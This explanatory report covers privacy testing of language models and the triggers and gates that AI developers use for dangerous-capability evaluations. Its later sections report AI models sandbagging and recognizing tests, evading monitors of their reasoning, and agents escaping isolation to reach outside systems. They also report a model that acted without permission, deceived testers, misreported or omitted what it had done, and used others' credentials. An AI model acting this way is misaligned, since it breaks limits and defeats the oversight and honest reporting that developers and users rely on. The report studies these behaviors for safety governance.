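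Memorized text is difficult to remove after training. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their largest model, and all of them also damaged its memory of similar texts that they wanted to keep. Preventing memorization during training has worked better. Apertus was trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss to make it harder for the model to learn a passage word for word. *Apertus* (2025) reports tests on book passages that the models had seen up to 128 times, with prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. The models' continuations overlapped with the real text no more than they did for unrelated books, with a Rouge-L score of about 0.18. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 8 billion weights and ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while models with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

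The more tokens the developer leaves out, the more training text the model needs. The models in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) had to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Leaving out 2 percent of tokens, as in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, would require only about 2 percent more text. But low word-for-word overlap doesn't prove that personal facts are safe. When Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, attackers could still recover the personal details. A model trained with Goldfish loss therefore needs a separate test for leaked facts.

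### Inferring whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to work out whether it was in the model's training data. The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the record and guesses that it was if the loss is low. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags. Many studies summarize the two rates with the AUC, which is the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

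The AUC can miss the most serious leaks. Suppose an attacker checks a million records, of which 1,000 were in the training data:

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 40% | 600 | 399,600 |
| Attack B | 5% | 0.001% | 50 | 10 |

Attack A flags more training records, but almost all of its flags are wrong. Attack B identifies 50 people with fairly high confidence, although its AUC could be barely above 0.5. Evaluators should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. This requires many unseen records, because with only 1,000, a single false positive puts the false-positive rate at 0.1 percent.

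Many attacks on language models have done little better than guessing. One reason is that loss depends mostly on how predictable a text is, and a single reading among billions of others changes it very little. The *Hubble* results show how much repetition matters. These are the AUCs of the simple loss attack on the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies | MMLU questions |
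|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but their test sets were flawed. They used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so an attacker could separate the two by looking for recent events, without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that such blind methods beat the published attacks. *FiMMIA* (2025) still found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the newer test sets it examined.

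*CheckMIABench* (2026) solves this with a checkpoint from the middle of a run. Texts the model saw before the checkpoint are members, and texts scheduled for later are non-members. Because the order is random, blind methods found no signal. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the most successful attack on the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, flagged 2.5 times as many members as guessing would, and its advantage shrank on larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared 18 attacks on data from every stage of training, after matching members and non-members, and the best AUC was 0.68. Curated mathematics data was much easier to detect than any other kind.

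These attacks might have failed only because they were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a much stronger one, for which the attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset. About half of these models have seen any given record. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss $\ell$ on record $z$ looks more like the losses of models that saw the record or of those that didn't:

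$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(\ell \mid z \text{ in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid z \text{ not in the training data})}$$

The team trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained once on a typical amount of text. It reached 0.80 when a model with 140 million weights went through its data ten times. However, the true-positive rate at the lowest false-positive rates, which is a more useful measure, sometimes fell in later passes even as the AUC rose.

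A developer could run this test on small models, but it would be impractical on a large one. Each attack used 128 reference models, and repeating the final training run of Granite 3.0 8B that many times would take more than 100 million GPU-hours. Holding back a random sample of records before training is more practical and gives the developer a fair set of non-members for simpler attacks.

Membership tests can't replace extraction tests, because an attack can detect that a record was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 records that the strong attack flagged most confidently, 713 were in the training data, whereas guessing would have found about 500. Even the most extractable of these would have required more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of extraction.

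### Bounding leaks with differential privacy

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. Differential privacy instead limits in advance what any attack on the model could learn about one part of the training data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ only in that part, and $M$ a training procedure that includes random noise. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

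$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each training example can change the weights in one step and adding random noise to the update. Google used this method for all of the pretraining of VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a bound of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, including a sequence can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 7.4 and add at most $\delta$ to it. If an attacker had a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a secret nine-digit number in a sequence, access to the model could raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion.

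The same inequality limits membership inference:

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

The guarantee covers one sequence, not one person or fact. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and treated each repeated sequence as a separate unit. Under the standard rule for groups, $k$ copies multiply $\varepsilon$ by $k$, so the protection disappears quickly:

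| Copies of a sequence | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 100% (no protection guaranteed) |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may be much less successful. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the same limitation for training prompts. Someone who contributes many prompts gets weaker protection than someone who contributes one, so developers with sensitive data may need a guarantee for each user.

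The bound also assumes that the developer implemented the method correctly and covered every use of the data. VaultGemma's tokenizer, for example, isn't private. Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning would leave the pretraining data unprotected. Canaries can help catch mistakes. If an attack on canaries planted once each reliably had a true-positive rate of 20 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least about 3, so a claimed value of 2 would be wrong.

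Google also ran an extraction test on about a million training samples. It found no memorization in VaultGemma, even when it counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10 percent. All the Gemma models without differential privacy had detectable memorization. But the privacy came at a high cost in performance:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
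| ARC Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma performs roughly like GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. Training also took a lot of computing, since the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, a very large amount for its size.

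### Sharing information with the wrong person

Differential privacy for training data can't protect what a user types into a chat or what an agent reads in an inbox. The model needs this information to do its job, so evaluators have to test whether the model shares it appropriately. Most such tests use contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a nurse may need a patient's medication list on the ward, but not when deciding whether to rent the patient a flat.

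*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) studies conversations in which one model tries to obtain another's private information, using four types of scenario:

| Does the situation call for the information? | Who is asking? | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No | Someone with no legitimate role | Withhold |
| No | Someone entitled to it in another setting | Withhold |
| Yes | Someone with no legitimate role | Withhold |
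| Yes | Someone with a legitimate role | Share |

A model that never shares anything is right in three of the four types, so the fourth type needs its own score, much as over-refusal needs one in tests for harmful output. Some tests lack this separate score. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), AgentDAM, a test for agents that use websites, counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, regardless of who receives it.

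*CI-Work* (2026) tests agents on workplace tasks. Each of its 125 basic scenarios normally contains four pieces of information that the agent needs to pass on and four that it should keep private. The rate of privacy violations ranged from 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 percent for Grok-3. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide to current products. With 125 scenarios, each rate has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4.5 points. That is small compared with the gap between these two models, but models with closer scores could be ranked in the wrong order.

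The labels are a larger source of doubt. GPT-5.2 both generated the test material for *CI-Work* and judged the results, so the scores partly reflect one model's judgments about what is appropriate to share at work. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that people often disagree about what counts as a privacy violation. Evaluators should have several people label a sample of scenarios and report results separately for those on which the labelers disagree.

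The setting can also affect how much a model discloses. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with a persistent memory of the user often disclosed sensitive details inappropriately. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to reveal private information after seeing other agents do so. A developer who tests a model alone, with an empty memory, may therefore underestimate how much it will disclose in a product that remembers its users or lets agents talk to each other. These tests can be run without the training data, but they require a post-trained model with the tools and memory it will have in use. The developer should repeat them whenever the tools or memory change.

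## When testing is escalated and what stops training or release

Full tests of privacy, robustness and harmful output take too long to run on every checkpoint, so a developer must decide when to run them and what to do about the results. A trigger point is a condition set in advance, such as reaching an amount of compute or a step in development, that requires the developer to run an evaluation. A gate is a rule that determines whether a result allows, delays or blocks further training, internal use or release. Both matter most for dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or could evade its developer's control.

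### How much a quick screen can miss

Suppose a quick screen flags 80 percent of the models that cross a danger threshold, and a full test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models it is run on. If the developer runs the full test only on flagged models, the two together catch $0.80 \times 0.90$, or 72 percent, of the dangerous models. A perfect full test would raise this only to 80 percent, because the developer wouldn't run it on the models the screen missed. Keeping the original full test but improving the screen to flag 98 percent would raise the total to 88 percent.

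The usual way to miss fewer dangerous models is to flag them at a lower score, which also flags more safe ones. This table uses invented figures for 100 checkpoints, of which 5 are dangerous:

| | Higher cutoff | Lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints flagged | 80% | 98% |
| Safe checkpoints flagged | 10% | 40% |
| Full tests needed | 13.5 | 42.9 |
| Dangerous checkpoints the full test catches | 3.6 | 4.4 |
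| Chance that a flagged checkpoint is dangerous | 30% | 11% |
| Chance that an unflagged checkpoint is dangerous | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The lower cutoff requires about three times as many full tests and catches 0.8 more dangerous checkpoints on average. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed model could do. Most flags at either cutoff are false alarms, so a flag justifies further testing but is weak grounds for cancelling a model.

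Running the full test on every model would catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones only if the test does equally well on those the screen misses. It may not, because both tests may miss the same models. If both consist of written questions, for example, neither will detect a model that is unusually good at operating hacking tools. If the full test caught only half of the dangerous models that the screen missed, running it on every model would catch 82 percent.

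Developers can't measure a screen's miss rate well, because so few models have crossed a danger threshold. They can partly check it by running the full test on a random sample of checkpoints the screen didn't flag. If all 30 checkpoints in a sample prove safe, up to about 10 percent of unflagged checkpoints could still be dangerous. That limit is optimistic, because neighbouring checkpoints are too alike to count as independent trials.

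OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses the same two steps. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that approximate a dangerous ability and compares the results with levels set in advance. A low score on some of these tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. To settle the question, OpenAI also considers attacks by human experts, expert advice and expensive outside evaluations, then makes what it calls a holistic judgment. This lets OpenAI discount a faulty test but makes the decision hard for outsiders to check.

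METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models trail the most capable ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests starting with low-cost tests and a threshold for general capability, and adding thresholds for particular hazards later. This approach saves work for developers of ordinary chat models. It suits specialized models less well, because a model trained mainly on biology could be dangerous in that field and still score poorly on a test of general capability.

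### Setting the warning line below the threshold

A developer who waits for a score to reach the danger threshold may react too late, since the model keeps improving between checks and tests often understate what it can do. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent on a test of cyberattack skills. The developer expects the score to rise by 12 points before the next check, estimates that a determined user could get 8 points more out of the model than the testers did, and allows 3 points for measurement error:

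$$60 - 12 - 8 - 3 = 37$$

A score of 37 percent or more then triggers the full test.

The 8 points are the elicitation gap. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, for example with better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or extra training on similar tasks. Repeated attempts help here, as with jailbreaks, because an attacker who can see which attempt worked needs only one success. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

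An allowance of 3 points for measurement error fits a test with 1,000 independent questions. With 100 questions, it would have to be about 9 points, which lowers the warning line to 31 percent. Checking twice as often would halve the expected growth and raise the line to 43 percent, provided the model improves steadily, which it may not. The models that Du and colleagues trained stayed at chance on MMLU for a long time before they began to improve, so an allowance based on their recent growth would have been close to zero just when the developer needed a larger one.

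Growth and the elicitation gap are expected shifts in a known direction, so they add up, and only the uncertainty around each estimate can partly cancel. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the three allowances like independent random errors, which would give $\sqrt{12^2+8^2+3^2}$, or 14.7 points, and a line at about 45.

A margin of this kind doesn't help if the test is a poor measure of the danger. A model could score 30 percent on the questions and still be able to carry out an attack they don't cover. To deal with such doubts, when OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as if it has, even without direct evidence.

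### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes its own version of these rules. The Code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement scheduled to start a year later. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, and treats evaluation as something that continues throughout a model's lifecycle.

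Under the chapter, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define themselves, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or other criteria. These evaluations don't have to meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations, but their results can require a broader or deeper assessment. Whatever the results, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the same order, with monitoring after release.

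The chapter requires state-of-the-art elicitation for full evaluations. Testers must match the effort that realistic misusers would make and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators without success.

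The chapter also requires a safety margin to allow for later capability gains, under-elicitation and safeguard failures. The first two correspond to the 12 and 8 points in the example above. The third has no counterpart there because that test measured the model's capabilities, not how well the developer could contain it.

Developers choose how much risk is acceptable. But CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, emphasizes that they have to define measurable risk tiers beforehand and may release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. A developer can therefore set a lenient limit and comply with it, but can't loosen it just because a promising model has exceeded it. Developers can still revise their frameworks between models, which weakens the rule over time. The Code also sets no common interval between light tests, so two developers who follow it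 may test at very different frequencies.

### From compute multiples to stages

The first company policies tied repeated testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods:

| Developer | First policy | When to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Every fourfold increase, and every three months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 (draft) | Every twofold increase |
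| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |

Such rules leave long gaps between tests within a single run. If a run uses compute at a constant rate, the last doubling takes up the second half of the run. A 120-day run could therefore go 60 days without a test under the twofold rule, 90 under the fourfold rule and 100 under the sixfold rule. Compute is also an imperfect guide to risk, because a new tool can make a model more dangerous without any further training. The three-month rules partly addressed this.

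An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three companies' policies. All three called for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The companies have since revised their policies, so the comparison is mainly useful as history.

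The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the twofold rule and set requirements for two capability levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI won't deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

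When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document defines severe harm as, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and sorts capabilities into three tiers. The upper two are, in shortened form:

| Area | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Lets small organizations scale up attacks by removing bottlenecks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
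| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection | Surpasses the best experts and can act without monitors reliably noticing |

The tier descriptions contain no test scores, so readers can't tell how close a model is to the next tier. In the loss-of-control tiers, a Tier 2 model can by definition evade many kinds of evaluation, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model is below that tier. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, it has no developed tiers and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before release.

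If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Those conditions can later serve as trigger points. For example, a justification that assumes a model has no access to a company's internal network no longer holds once someone connects the model to that network.

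Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets alert thresholds meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical capability level, which is the same idea as the warning line at 37 percent. Once a model reaches such a level, the framework requires a review of the safety case before release. It requires the same review for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

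Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold rule but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The company has since focused on what the tests contain. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argues that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Even tests run on schedule can therefore miss dangers that appear only after several messages.

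By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of use to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which models train and work in sandboxes (isolated computing environments); internal, in which employees use them for practical work; and external. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. As the model gains access, its own behavior and the controls around it become more important.

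Scheduling tests by stage rather than by compute multiple has the advantage of putting a test before each increase in what the model can reach. But one stage may include months of training, so the developer also needs gates within it. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often monitors flag misbehavior from one training step to the next, which helps the company decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

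### Which version of the model a result covers

Dangerous-capability tests on different versions of a model answer different questions:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Snapshot from training | Is the model approaching a threshold? |
| Finished model without safeguards | What could someone do with it if the safeguards failed? |
| Finished model with safeguards | Do the safeguards prevent this? |

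Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model refuses 70 percent of the questions in a weapons test and answers 60 percent of the rest correctly. It scores 18 percent, below a warning threshold of 37 percent, even though it is able to score 60. Testers therefore need to measure ability using a version that doesn't refuse, then test separately whether the refusals and filters can be bypassed.

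OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document for two models named Astra and Sol, covers capabilities and safeguards in separate sections and lists separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels of biological capability. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog commentary by thezvi that quotes the card at length, both models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached the High level for AI self-improvement.

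Updates also need their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update of two existing models, with new sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, false statements and whether the models obey restrictions. A few days after the GPT-6.2 models came out, OpenAI introduced a version for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news article, reports that this version had its own threshold findings. It resisted jailbreaks better but refused slightly more legitimate requests in a test with difficult prompts.

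An earlier snapshot's result may not hold for the released model, even when a developer tests several snapshots, as Anthropic does. Later training can add skills or weaken refusals, as Lu and colleagues found with preference training, and the finished model may have tools that the snapshot lacked. If a snapshot passes a full test, the developer should at least repeat the quick screen on the finished model, and repeat the full test if the screen score has risen by more than the margin allowed for.

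Fixing a model can also make earlier test results out of date. The GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, reports that OpenAI changed both models' refusals for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks declined. Any jailbreak score from before that change comes from a version that OpenAI didn't release.

A failure rate measured without safeguards should not be read as the failure rate of a product. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, completed an unauthorized attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these tests, so the 29.2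 percent rate is weak evidence of how often customers would see such an attack. The increase from one model to the next is still worrying, because the safeguards have more attacks to stop.

### When a model recognizes the test

The institute also cautioned that the models may have behaved differently because they knew they were in a simulation. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run.

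A rise of that size can make a model look safer without any change in how it behaves in use. If $a$ is the share of cases in which the model recognizes the test, $u$ its rate of misbehavior when it doesn't and $v$ its rate when it does, the test measures

$$m = (1-a)\,u + a\,v$$

Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it does not recognize that it is being tested, and in 2 percent when it does. If it recognizes 2 percent of the tests, the measured misbehavior rate is 9.8 percent. If it recognizes 20.6 percent, the measured rate is 8.4 percent. If it recognized 90 percent, the measured rate would be 2.8 percent, while users would still see misbehavior in 10 percent of cases.

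Sandbagging could do more damage to a capability test. If a model with a true score of 45 percent recognized 20.6 percent of the questions as part of a test and deliberately failed them, it would score 35.7 percent, below the warning line of 37. The loss of 9.3 points is larger than the 8 points the developer had allowed for poor elicitation.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI studied how models respond to warnings and found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The company suggests that this depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, but its failure rate was not a reliable estimate of the failure rate in real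 use.

The GPT-6.2 card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and that the newer model is better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi concludes that without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. Two models are too few to establish that, but the increase is a good reason to give less weight to a falling misbehavior rate when evaluation awareness is rising.

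OpenAI tries to make its tests harder for models to recognize by building them from real use. It takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has several models continue from the same point. For agents, a second model imitates tool responses, and mistakes in the imitation can reveal that the situation is a test. OpenAI also gives auditor agents a lot of compute to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The company turns such findings into fixed tests for later models. Because a newer model may recognize a test that an older one did not, the realism of these tests must be checked again for every generation.

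### Harm before release

The gates in most of the early policies came before deployment. Several incidents in 2026 happened earlier, while OpenAI was still training or testing its models:

| Date | Event | What OpenAI held back |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced a slowdown | Frontier training |
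| September 20 | An agent in a training run got past network filtering | That run, then all training, testing and tool use with the most capable models |
| September 28 | News that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed internal safety tests | Its planned October release |
| October 1 | Training resumed without internet access | |

In the July incident, the test caused the harm. According to Eastern Eye, it involved more than 1,000 agents, which reached systems outside OpenAI while trying to complete their assignment. A release gate could not have prevented this, because testers had to run the model to find out what it could do. They should have had to prove that the isolation would hold before giving the agents their tools.

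Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI was pausing frontier training efforts and shifting resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. If OpenAI confirmed that Astra reached that level, that alone would call for safeguards during development under the Preparedness Framework.

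On September 20, an agent that OpenAI had meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. Instant detection would have shortened the episode by only about 9 percent. A rule that automatically suspended the run at the alert, while people investigated, would have helped far more.

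The wider pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This claim does not rule out harder routes or routes the agents failed to find.

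Outside testers also found problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, so the gate depends on OpenAI's own claim until someone repeats the attack on the repaired system.

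During the pause, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, however, it was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

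Apollo Research's later assignment at OpenAI suggests how such an argument could work. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo is to assess: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because if a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of observed attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater ability to evade monitoring therefore matters for the whole argument.

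### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one in the September 20 incident. It was better at complex tasks than its predecessor but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

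Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent agent may be more willing to bypass restrictions. A developer who tests only how many tasks an agent completes would count part of this regression as an improvement.

Capability levels alone have not stopped a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models although all three reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework allows such releases if the safeguards are sufficient. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior. Jain named the behaviors that fell short but gave no score or cutoff, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing or whether a later model had to meet the same standard. The GPT-6.2 card says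 its two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Gates for internal use

Employees may use a model for months before customers do. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period before a developer may use a checkpoint internally for anything else. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an outside auditor and then wait. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The hash partly solves the version problem, because it proves which weights the waiting period applies to.

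Testers learn more from a waiting period when they run more realistic tasks. If they run 1,000 independent tasks a day for 10 days and see no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03 percent. At that rate, a model given 100,000 similar tasks a day by employees would fail seriously on about 30 of them. If testing continued for 90 days without a serious failure, that figure would drop to about 3 a day. But the proposal exempts continued training of a checkpoint's own weights, so it would not have stopped the run in which the agent reached the chatbot on September 20. The waiting period would need to be combined with isolation and a gate for training.

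Outside evaluators have also mostly worked late in the process. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, notes that these evaluators have usually tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although many risks depend on how developers use models internally. It recommends continuous assessment inside the companies, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate serious findings.

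In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the firms can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models while they train. Such access allows assessors to look for problems long before a model is finished.

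The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

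Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo can therefore warn the public about a problem in its reports, but the published terms give it no power to stop a training run or a release.
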